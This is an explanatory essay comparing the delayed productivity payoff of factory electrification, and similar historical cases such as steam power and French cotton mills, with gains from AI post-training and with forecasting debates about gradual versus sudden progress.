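# Delayed Payoffs from Complementary Inventions: Factory Electrification, the Productivity J-Curve and AI Post-Training

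## What is a delayed payoff, and what would count as one in AI?

A delayed payoff is a large gain in usable value that arrives well after the invention that made it possible, because other inventions were needed first. The usual example is the electric motor, which took about forty years to raise factory output much. Economists have studied such lags mainly to explain why productivity figures can stay flat while a new technology spreads. People who forecast AI care about them because developers get a good deal of a model's usefulness from work they do after its main training run. At first glance, this work somewhat resembles redesigning a factory around the motor. It is harder to say whether the two are really the same kind of thing, and answering that requires defining some terms.

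### The core technology and its complements

The core technology is the invention that makes a new use possible in principle. A complementary innovation is a further invention, design or way of working without which the core technology yields little of its value. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020) count new processes, products, business models and skills as complementary innovations. Much of the spending on these is intangible investment, which builds something of lasting value to the firm but often isn't recorded as investment in official statistics.

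Some core technologies attract far more of these complements than others. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries using it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as examples, and judges that AI meets all the conditions. (Economists shorten the term to "GPT", which has nothing to do with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models. That one stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".)

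The theory depends mostly on the core technology prompting further inventions. In a 1995 paper that *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites on this point, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a loop between the makers of the core technology and the industries that use it. A better motor gives manufacturers more reason to redesign machines around motors. The redesigned machines enlarge the market for motors, which encourages motor makers to improve their motors again. But neither side captures all the benefit it creates for the other, so each tends to invest too little and too late, and each has some reason to wait for the other to invest first.

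That loop can delay the payoff for a long time. In Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg's growth model, *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a new general-purpose technology affects the economy only once enough compatible inputs exist. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while people build those inputs, then grow faster. If the core technology keeps improving in the meantime, the gain is larger when the complements arrive.

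### How developers build a model

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, images or other data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model, called a base model, has learned a great deal about the world but is awkward to use because it continues text, so it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions.

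Post-training is further training of the base model. Developers may train it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) draw the boundary much wider. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they use "post-training enhancements" for almost anything that improves a model after its initial training, including better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. They also include scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it steps, memory, tools or copies of itself to work with. Prompts and scaffolding don't change the model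 itself, so Bengio and colleagues put scaffolding in a later stage, when a model is assembled into a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat window, web access and several models inside it.

To compare such different improvements in a common unit, Davidson and colleagues propose the compute-equivalent gain, where compute is the amount of calculation used in training. If an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with compute *C*, and an unenhanced model would need compute *C′* to reach the higher score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised that score as much as five times the training compute would have. This does not mean the model is five times better in general, because an enhancement often helps in one domain, while extra pretraining tends to help in most.

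### Elicitation, creation and a working test

Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI* gives the example of early language models, which answered hard mathematics problems immediately, without working through them. The same models did much better when users prompted them to work step by step. The users supplied no mathematics, so the models must in some sense already have had the ability.

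It is less clear that all post-training works this way. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making behaviour already within a model's reach more likely and extending what the model can reach. Reinforcement learning has a reputation for creating new abilities, but it can also just make old behaviour more frequent, so the name of a method doesn't settle which of the two it does. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the answer may also differ between models. It describes experiments in which the base model had the separate skills for a task but had never seen them combined, and reinforcement learning taught it combinations that carried over to other tasks. If so, how much post-training can add depends on what the base model can already do.

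The comparison with electrification depends less on this dispute than one might expect. The layout of a modern factory was a new idea, but it still counts as a complement to the electric motor because it got its value from the motor. Similarly, post-training could create a new ability and still bring a delayed payoff, provided that the ability depends on what pretraining put in place. Davidson and colleagues note that enhancements often start to work only once models are large enough, which is some sign of this dependence.

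A workable test for a delayed payoff is whether later work makes the same base model, or one of the same quality, far more useful. Gains from a larger pretraining run count instead as progress in the core technology. In practice, developers tend to change the base model and the later work at the same time and publish little about either, so outsiders will often have to estimate how much each contributed. There is also no agreed minimum for the delay. It seems most sensible to count from the date when base models of the required quality first existed, because counting from a product's release date can miss a wait that took place inside the company.

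### Three lags that are easy to confuse

There are at least three delays between a core technology and its effect on the economy, and different people have to do the work that ends each one. The decades electricity took to pay off and the time it took to turn language models into chatbots are mostly different kinds of delay.

The technical lag is the time between the arrival of a core technology and the point when its makers work out how to get a particular use from it. In AI, those makers are researchers, most of them at a handful of companies. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and could already do some simple useful tasks, but ChatGPT, which used a later model from the same line, didn't come out until the end of 2022. Aschenbrenner gives much of the credit for ChatGPT's success to training on human ratings, which got the model to apply its abilities to the user's question. The base model had also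 improved by then, so this is not a pure example of a technical lag.

The next delay is the product lag, the time between a technical advance and a product that ordinary people can use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, give an example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. For nearly a year, ChatGPT users could choose models that reason at length before answering from a menu, but hardly any did. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI made a fairly simple design change with GPT-5, adding a switch that picks the model automatically.

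The adoption lag is the time between a product becoming available and work changing in the firms that use it. Shortening it depends on managers, employees, regulators and insurers, over whom AI companies have only limited influence. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* cites an early estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in telling customers that they use too little AI, but the gap may still be real. The term also fails to separate the adoption lag from the product lag, since people may get no value from an ability because nobody has built a suitable product around it.

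These lags need different measurements, and evidence about one can't simply be used as evidence about another. The scheme Narayanan uses tracks model capabilities with benchmark tests, products with studies of how much a tool helps its users, and adoption with surveys and economic indicators. A long delay in rebuilding factories is good evidence about how slowly firms reorganise, but much weaker evidence about how long a research team needs to find a better training method.

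Forecasters' best-known disagreement about speed is over how quickly AI will be adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one camp that expects regulatory approval, liability and organisational change to slow adoption however capable AI becomes. The other camp replies that AI, unlike past technologies, may be able to help install itself. The two camps could both be right about the technical lag and still disagree about adoption.

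The lags can also interact, so that slow adoption makes the eventual change more abrupt. Aschenbrenner suggests that firms may still be working out how to use today's awkward models when much better ones arrive that need hardly any integration. Most of the value of the intermediate models would then never have reached the economy, and the gain would come all at once.

### A jump is not the same as faster growth

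For "abrupt", we can use the definition of a discontinuity in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical cases for use in AI forecasting. A discontinuity is progress far above what would be expected from the past trend. Its size is the number of years earlier a result arrived than it would have at the old rate of progress. Anything above ten years counts as substantial, and a hundred years or more as large. A growth-rate change is a lasting shift to faster or slower progress, with or without a jump at the start.

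Take an invented technology whose performance rises by 2 units a year until year 4. It could then go on in any of these ways:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 |
| Faster growth only | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 |
| Jump and faster growth | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 |

In the top row, year 5 brings 30 units, which is fifteen years of progress at the old rate and so a discontinuity of fourteen years. The old pace then resumes. In the middle row, year 5 brings only 6 units, a discontinuity of two years, which is too small to be notable by this standard. But the pace has permanently tripled, and if both rows continue, the middle row catches up in year 11 and leads from then on. A search for discontinuities would therefore record the top row's jump and miss the more important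 change in the middle row.

Widely spaced measurements can also make gradual progress look like a jump. Someone who measured the middle row only in years 4 and 12 would find 16 and then 64. That is twenty-four years of progress at the earlier rate in only eight years, so they would report a sixteen-year jump that never happened. Real histories can also combine a jump with faster progress afterward. AI Impacts found that the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft's 1956 airspeed record was a nineteen-year discontinuity, and that the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before.

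Change can also be fast without a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for growth that keeps speeding up along a single curve. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but which you still would not want to ski down. He was discussing a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

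### Why anyone asks

The question matters because people disagree about how suddenly very capable AI will arrive. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* says that gradualists expect investment and capabilities to ramp up continuously. Paul Christiano, who defended this view against Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021, had earlier stated it as a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

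Gradualism is appealing partly because the inputs to AI seem to grow steadily. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling, and that more efficient algorithms add about the same again. Compute is expensive and requires building data centres, so it is hard to see how the total could grow a hundredfold overnight. If capabilities follow the inputs, they should not jump suddenly either.

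The gradualist argument might not apply to a delayed payoff, because the compute and investment have already gone into the base model and only an idea about how to use it is missing. Such ideas can be cheap to apply. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. If one of these ideas unlocked a lot of ability at once, a chart of compute or spending might show nothing unusual that year. Aschenbrenner relies heavily on smooth trend lines, but he leaves this category of improvement, which he calls "unhobbling", off his graph of them and expects "step-changes in usefulness" from it. This possibility matters more than it used to, since Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Extra compute at the time of use does cost money, so the gradualist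 argument still applies to the extent that a payoff depends on it.

Gradualists also reply more generally that many people are looking for ways to make models useful, so they should find crude versions of any big improvement before the full version. A long series of modest unlocks would look smooth from outside. Yudkowsky answered that a forerunner can have nearly all the ingredients of a later success and almost none of its effect. Both arguments are coherent, so people turn to history. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the observation that large jumps in past technologies seem to be rare, and examines whether artificial general intelligence is likely to be an exception. That observation depends on the historical record, and if the record tends to leave out payoffs that came late and through complements, jumps of this kind could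 be more common than they look.

Safety testing has the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer who tests a model before release learns what it can do with the methods available then, but someone may find a better method soon after. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

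## Why did factory electrification take about forty years to pay off?

An American factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In between, manufacturers bought many motors but mostly installed them in factories that still worked much as they had under steam. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which draws on engineering journals and the proceedings of technical societies, shows that the gain depended much more on where motors were placed in the factory than on how much coal they saved.

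### Four ways to power a machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter countershafts, and more belts connected the countershafts to the machines. Under this system, called direct drive, machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another layout suited the work better. Belts passed between floors through holes that could let fire spread, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers. All the shafting turned all day, however few machines were in use. Contemporary estimates of the power needed just to turn it ranged from a third to three-quarters of the engine's output. Workers in a large plant also had to oil and tighten thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and a single breakdown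 could stop a room or the entire factory.

The earliest electric factories replaced only the engine. In this arrangement, called electric line shaft drive, a motor turned the same shafts, so the building, the rows of machines and the friction all stayed as they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms with cheap power from a dam upriver. Manufacturers had to change only one end of a system they already understood, and a shoe factory in Maine kept using line shaft drive until 1962. By 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for a small workshop, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. A large factory generally did better with its own steam engine unless it could get cheap water power.

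During the 1890s some manufacturers switched to group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a fairly short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, spread over perhaps forty shops. Managers could now shut down one department while the others ran, and could run each shaft in whatever direction suited the room. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward with belts and one long shaft. Machines that did related work could stand together, and many owners paid less for fire insurance because their walls and floors had fewer holes. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the largest of these savings was less than 1% of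 the cost of the product.

Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. The machines could then stand in the order of the work, and an owner could move one without disturbing the rest. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been, skylights could let in light and air, and the roof could be lighter because it no longer carried the shafting. Eliminating the shafting's friction sometimes nearly doubled the share of the original energy that did useful work. But the equipment for unit drive usually cost more than the equipment for group drive. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while a group motor had to handle only its group's average load plus a safety margin, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Devine judges that savings on energy, oiling and belt repairs often outweighed the extra equipment cost, but only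 slightly.

Electric drive appealed to factory owners because it raised output; few would have rebuilt a factory for a slight saving on power. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive had often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed it even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. These were enthusiasts talking to other engineers, and disappointed owners were presumably less keen to give talks, so 20 to 30% is probably too high for a typical factory.

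*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials took up more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Improving the route that work took through the factory was therefore at least as promising a way to save money as cutting the coal bill. Oddly, some engineers had understood this by about 1901, roughly two decades before the gains showed up in national figures.

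### What the national figures show

The table shows electricity's share of the horsepower available for driving machinery alongside the productivity indexes for American manufacturing that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961. Devine gives both sets of figures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and capital productivity is output per unit of capital input.

| Year | Electric share of mechanical drive | Labour productivity (1879 = 100) | Capital productivity (1879 = 100) |
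|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 0% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1889 | under 1% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% in the next ten years. More unusually, capital productivity rose by half in a decade, after forty years in which manufacturers had used more and more capital for each unit of output. Buying more machinery usually raises labour productivity but lowers capital productivity. The sharp rise in both suggests that owners were getting more out of the machines they had, perhaps because goods moved through the factory faster and machines stood idle less.

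The horsepower column somewhat overstates electricity's share of the work by 1929. Unit drive needed far more motor capacity than group drive to run the same machines, so a factory that switched from group to unit drive added to the electric total without using more power.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same break in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The First World War might have distorted the 1919 figure, so they also checked annual data on labour productivity. Its trend growth rose from 1.5% a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1% between 1919 and 1929, so the break is not just a product of the war.

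Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major branches of manufacturing in the 1920s, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the decade before. The economist Arnold Harberger contrasted growth that raises everything together, like yeast, with growth that pops up here and there, like mushrooms. David and Wright use his comparison to describe the 1920s as yeast-like. Such broad growth suggests a common cause, and electricity is an obvious candidate, but there are others.

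### Why owners kept their old factories

The standard explanation of the delay comes from the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote when economists were wondering why computers had not yet raised productivity. David blames slow electrification on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", in a passage that *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt* quotes.

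Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old steam-driven mill makes a yard of cloth for 90 cents, with 60 going to wages and 30 to materials and fuel. A new electric mill would spend only 45 cents on wages and the same 30 on materials and fuel, but its builder must also recover 20 cents a yard in construction costs, for a total of 95 cents. The old mill's owner has already paid for construction and can't get that money back by closing, so the owner compares 90 cents with 95 and keeps using steam. Someone building a mill from scratch would have to recover the same 20 cents a yard for a steam mill, so they compare 110 cents for steam with 95 for electricity and choose electricity. Both are making the right decision, so electricity spreads only as fast as old mills wear out and new ones open, even though it is the better technology.

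North Carolina's cotton mills followed a similar pattern. Damron assembled state records from 1905 to 1926 on 714 of them. Electricity became the most common power source among new mills before it did among all mills, and after 1915 the large majority of new mills opened with it. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no mill had electricity. Mills that burned coal switched more quickly than mills with water wheels, whose power was nearly free once the wheel was installed. Massachusetts had an older textile industry, and in 1929 its cotton mills bought only 41% of their power from utilities, compared with 77% in North Carolina.

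Adding some motors to an old mill seems to have achieved little. Damron finds that mills running entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. For mills that combined electricity with steam or water, the difference was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison doesn't adjust for lasting differences between mills, so the 11% difference may exist because better managers were more likely to electrify fully. Still, the results fit David's view that old equipment limited what owners could gain from new equipment.

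David's explanation accounts less well for the timing. Some mills wear out every year, so his explanation alone would predict a gradual rise in productivity rather than a surge after 1919. David and Wright therefore add several changes that came close together, starting with the supply of power. By Devine's figures, 64% of factory motor capacity in 1909 ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on utility power. Bigger power stations and longer transmission lines had made utility power cheaper, and its price fell substantially in real terms between 1914 and 1917. It also helped that utilities largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks with money from large holding companies.

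Labour also became more expensive. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this immigration, and new laws kept it low afterwards. The hourly wage in industry, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. In the invented example, a 50% rise in wages raises the old mill's cost from 90 cents a yard to 120. The new mill's cost, including construction, rises from 95 cents to only 117.5, so replacing a mill that still works now saves money.

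David and Wright think the labour market and the new factories also made each other more productive. Disruption was more costly in an electrified plant, which made reliable, long-serving workers more valuable, and a separate motor gave each worker more control over the job. Higher wages meanwhile led firms to hire more selectively and workers to change jobs less often. If they are right, this would help explain why labour and capital productivity tended to rise in the same industries.

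Owners also needed money to electrify. The 1920s were a good time to invest, so many firms were building anyway and could design a plant around unit drive from the start. In Damron's 1915 records for other industries, corporations were much more likely than individual owners to use electricity, although most of that gap disappears after allowing for industry and invested capital. Lack of finance may well have held smaller firms back, but the evidence is only suggestive.

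### How much of the surge was electricity?

If several changes reinforced one another, there may be no single correct answer to how much of the surge electricity caused. For example, if a factory gains only when it has both the motor and the new layout, the whole gain depends on each. Henry Ford's assembly methods, mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processes all spread in the same years. Some of these depended heavily on electricity, while others could have worked without it. Ford's Highland Park plant used both group and unit drive.

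Economists have nevertheless tried to estimate the share. Damron reports estimates of a quarter to a half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth between 1919 and 1929, citing David's 1990 paper and Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer's *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019). On Kendrick's figures, even a quarter would be more than 1% a year, which is faster than manufacturing productivity had grown from all causes in the previous three decades.

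In a 2017 draft of the same paper, Bakker and colleagues explain how they looked for electricity's indirect effects, using a method close to David's. They compared manufacturing industries by fitting a line of this form:

acceleration in productivity growth = *a* + *b* × growth in electric motor power per hour worked

If *b* is positive, industries that added motors faster also sped up more, and the size of *b* measures how much of the acceleration is associated with motors. But an industry with good managers or rising demand may buy more motors and also improve for other reasons, in which case *b* overstates the motors' effect. Bakker and colleagues urge caution about their own results because economists have no agreed way to measure such effects.

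They also rebuilt Kendrick's estimates for 38 industries. Kendrick had missed much of the rise in workers' education, so he counted some of the improvement in the workforce as technical progress. The revision lowers annual productivity growth in the private economy from 1899 to 1941 from 1.7% to 1.3%. The revised figures still show a surge in the 1920s, when manufacturing contributed about three-quarters of the private economy's productivity growth. But Bakker and colleagues reject the idea that electricity drove growth mainly through spillovers, meaning gains that other industries received without paying for them. They give more credit to how easily better firms could displace worse ones in the American economy. Electricity could still have accounted for a quarter or more of manufacturing's growth in one decade without being the main source of growth across the economy over four decades.

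Damron's factory-level results allow a rough check. He compares each cotton mill before and after electrification, and with mills that did not switch at the same time, and finds a gain of about 10% in output per worker and 9% in total factor productivity. Plants in other industries that he could trace between 1915 and 1920 gained more, about 25% per worker. Electricity's share of mechanical drive rose by 25 percentage points during the 1920s. If a quarter of manufacturing had electrified for the first time and gained 25%, output per worker across the sector would have risen by about 6%, but it rose by 72%.

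This arithmetic is crude, because a share of horsepower is not a share of output, and Damron's method misses any benefit that reached electrified and unelectrified factories alike. But the gap is large enough that replacing the remaining steam engines probably explains only a small part of the surge. If electricity caused a quarter or a half of the surge, much of that must have come from factories that already had motors and reorganised around them.

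Damron's own evidence for reorganisation is indirect. The records don't describe floor plans, so he eliminates other explanations. Electrified mills used more power and more spindles per worker, but these account for little of the gain. The mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and he finds no sign that they made better cloth. That leaves reorganisation, which is plausible given what engineers said at the time, though something else the records don't show could also have contributed.

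International evidence makes it harder to credit electricity alone for the American productivity surge of the 1920s. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity boost as it spread. If motors and new layouts had been enough, the other countries should have had similar surges. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, essentially argue that a technology's effect depends on what else is happening when it matures. This seems right for America, where wages, power prices and investment all moved in a helpful direction at once. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because one can nearly always find some missing condition in a country that had no surge.

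Researchers also dispute whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. Petralia (2018) describes a 2004 study by Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas, who examined the patents of publicly traded companies in the 1920s and concluded that it was not. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) also uses patents and reaches the opposite conclusion. The disagreement may reflect the choice of patents and measures as much as anything about electricity. It has little bearing on the delay, because patents can show whether inventors in many fields built on electrical work but don't measure whether rearranging a factory's machines raised its output.

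### Was redesign really the slow part?

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge the usual explanation more directly in *Powering Up Productivity*. They argue that factories benefited quickly wherever electricity was cheap, and that most just had to wait for cheap electricity.

Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so counties near a hydroelectric station got cheaper power. Industries that used a lot of power had more to gain from it. The researchers therefore measured how much productivity in these industries rose relative to other industries in counties within 70 kilometres of a station, and compared this with the same difference in counties further away. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced an entire industry nationwide, such as a new machine, or all industries in a county, such as a good harbour. Their data cover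 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940.

They found that by 1900, being near a power station had raised labour productivity by 4% in an industry with high power needs (75th percentile) compared with one with low needs (25th percentile). The difference reached about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When they ignored location and compared industries across the country, no clear benefit appeared until 1930. The familiar long lag could therefore come from averaging a few places with cheap power and many without.

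The evidence for a 4% difference by 1900 is weaker than the evidence for the gains by 1920. The map of power stations dates from 1912, and when Fiszbein and colleagues used stations that already existed in 1900, the results were much noisier and showed no gain until 1920. A 4% difference is also a lot to expect when electricity drove less than 5% of the country's machinery, even if factories near the stations used more of it.

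It is also unclear whether these are the gains Devine and David had in mind. The researchers could see that factories near hydropower had changed within about ten years, with more capital per worker and a different mix of jobs, so some kind of reorganisation could happen fast. But they could not see whether a factory used group or unit drive, and their method could detect only benefits that were larger in power-hungry industries. The main benefit of unit drive was that work could follow a better route through the factory, which might help a factory with many light machines as much as a flour mill. A surge in productivity from better routing could therefore have spread across manufacturing in the 1920s without widening the gap they measured. Their evidence weakens the claim that factories were slow to learn, but it doesn't show that all the benefits of unit drive arrived early.

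Damron's evidence supports their view that supply was important. In his data for other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than the most distant group. He treats long-distance transmission as a complementary technology. One could equally count it as part of the core technology, but either way, a manufacturer without it could not compensate by rearranging the factory floor.

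Nobody has measured how much of the forty years went to redesigning factories and how much to waiting for equipment and power supply to improve, but the dates allow a rough division. Until about 1900, electricity wasn't ready for most large factories. Before 1885, electric motors usually delivered less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motor, which Nikola Tesla invented in 1888 and Westinghouse began selling in 1892, was lighter, cheaper and simpler than the direct-current kind and didn't spark. But it ran well at only one speed, which was a serious drawback while a single machine tool had to do many jobs. Utilities began supplying more alternating current only after the first generating station at Niagara Falls was finished in 1895.

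For roughly the next fifteen years, engineers knew about unit drive, but most manufacturers lacked cheap utility power, suitable machines or both. The steam turbine, which made large power stations much more economical, became the dominant type of engine for generating electricity only around 1917. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30% of their range to take individual motors, and the engineer F. B. Duncan was calling for a complete redesign of machine tools. Specialised tools, which needed fewer speeds and so suited the alternating-current motor, spread during the same period. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend.

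From about 1917, cheap power and good motors were widely available, and the main work left was replacing old plants and rearranging new ones. Unit drive became the most common method during the 1920s, although a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926. On this reckoning, motors, machine tools and power supply account for well over half of the forty years, and rebuilding then took perhaps ten to fifteen. Those ten to fifteen years are the fairer measure of the delay between a technology becoming good enough and factories making full use of it. The delay could be shorter where conditions were right from the beginning. Printers wanted clean, steady power, and Fiszbein and colleagues note that their industry already used mostly electric power by 1900 and that much of it switched rapidly to unit drive. The Government Printing Office in Washington found room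 for forty more presses in the same building.

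## Did steam, computers and other technologies show the same lag?

Several other technologies also took decades to pay off, though often for different reasons than the electric motor. The table compares four well-known delays by when the core technology first worked, which complement was missing, who had to supply it, and how soon the payoff came once the complement existed. It also includes X-rays, which doctors used almost immediately, and chess programs, which made computers much better at chess without any change to the hardware.

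| Case | Core worked | Missing complement | Who had to supply it | Payoff once it existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power, Britain | 1769 | Boilers for high pressure; railways | Engineers, boiler makers, railway companies | Within about 20 years |
| Cotton spinning, France | 1760s–1770s, in Britain | Good mill layouts and ways to manage workers | Mill owners | Gradual, over about 30 years |
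| Computers, United States | 1950s–1970s, depending on the machine | Cheaper hardware, software, new ways of working | Chip makers, programmers, firms using computers | Hard to date; surge after 1995 |
| Shipping container | 1956 | Cranes, ships, common sizes | Ports, shipping lines, standards bodies, unions | About 5 years |
| X-rays | 1895 | Almost none | Nobody | Weeks |
| Chess on home computers | 1994–1997 | Better programs | Programmers | Immediate |

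### Steam power in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Britain was slow to install it. In 1800 steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower, less than a third as much as water wheels. Steam power matched water power only in 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much all this added to British productivity. He used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker into a part that comes from having more equipment and a part that comes from better technology. For engines in mines and factories, the calculation is roughly:

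yearly contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth in steam horsepower per worker) + (saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP ÷ number of years)

Between 1870 and 1910, for example, engines earned 2.2% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, which gives 0.09 percentage points. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which comes to 0.05 points a year over forty years. The total is therefore 0.14 points. Crafts made similar estimates for railways:

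| Contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts puts steam's lag at about 80 years, twice as long as electricity's. In the published version of the paper, Crafts (2004) dates steam's peak impact to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. These estimates leave out spillovers to other industries. Earlier research had found such spillovers to be negligible before 1850, so counting them would probably make the payoff look even later.

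Factories mostly had to wait for high-pressure engines that they could run economically. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Cornish tin mines used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there, but textile mills could not run them economically until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Progress was then fairly quick. In a typical Lancashire mill, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £20.4 in 1830 to £13.4 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. A mid-century high-pressure engine needed 5 pounds of coal to do the work that Watt's engine had done with 12.5.

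It is debatable whether this was a delayed payoff. The high-pressure engine was an improvement to the steam engine itself, so the core technology was still immature for much of the 80 years, as electric motors were before about 1900. The railway is a better example of a complement, since it combined the engine with track, signals and brakes to do something that Watt's customers could not. The first major line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. In their first two decades, railways added four times as much to productivity growth as all the engines in mines and factories. They required capital equal to 30% of GDP by 1855, but the payoff took much less than 80 years.

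### French cotton mills

British inventors developed the main cotton-spinning machines, the jenny, the water frame and the mule, in the 1760s and 1770s. The machines raised output per worker immediately. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) cites an estimate that the first version of the jenny alone tripled it. Until then, women had spun most yarn at home, but the new machines usually needed water power and closer supervision, so owners had to move the work into mills. At first they didn't know how to build or run a good mill.

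The problems were practical. One worker had to be able to tend two spinning mules placed back to back, which set a minimum width for the building. The machines' vibrations could shake the walls apart, and gas lamps could set fire to the cotton dust. Home spinners had earned a fixed rate for each piece, but this made little sense in a mill where the whole production line set the pace. British owners took about two generations to work out how to manage their workers efficiently.

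Juhász and colleagues compared government surveys of 340 French mills in 1806 and 528 mills around 1840. Average output per worker became about 2.3 times as high (they report this as an 82% rise, which is a difference in logarithms). Most of the improvement came from unproductive mills disappearing. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th, but by 1840 that ratio had fallen to 3.2. Only 5% of the 1806 mills survived until 1840.

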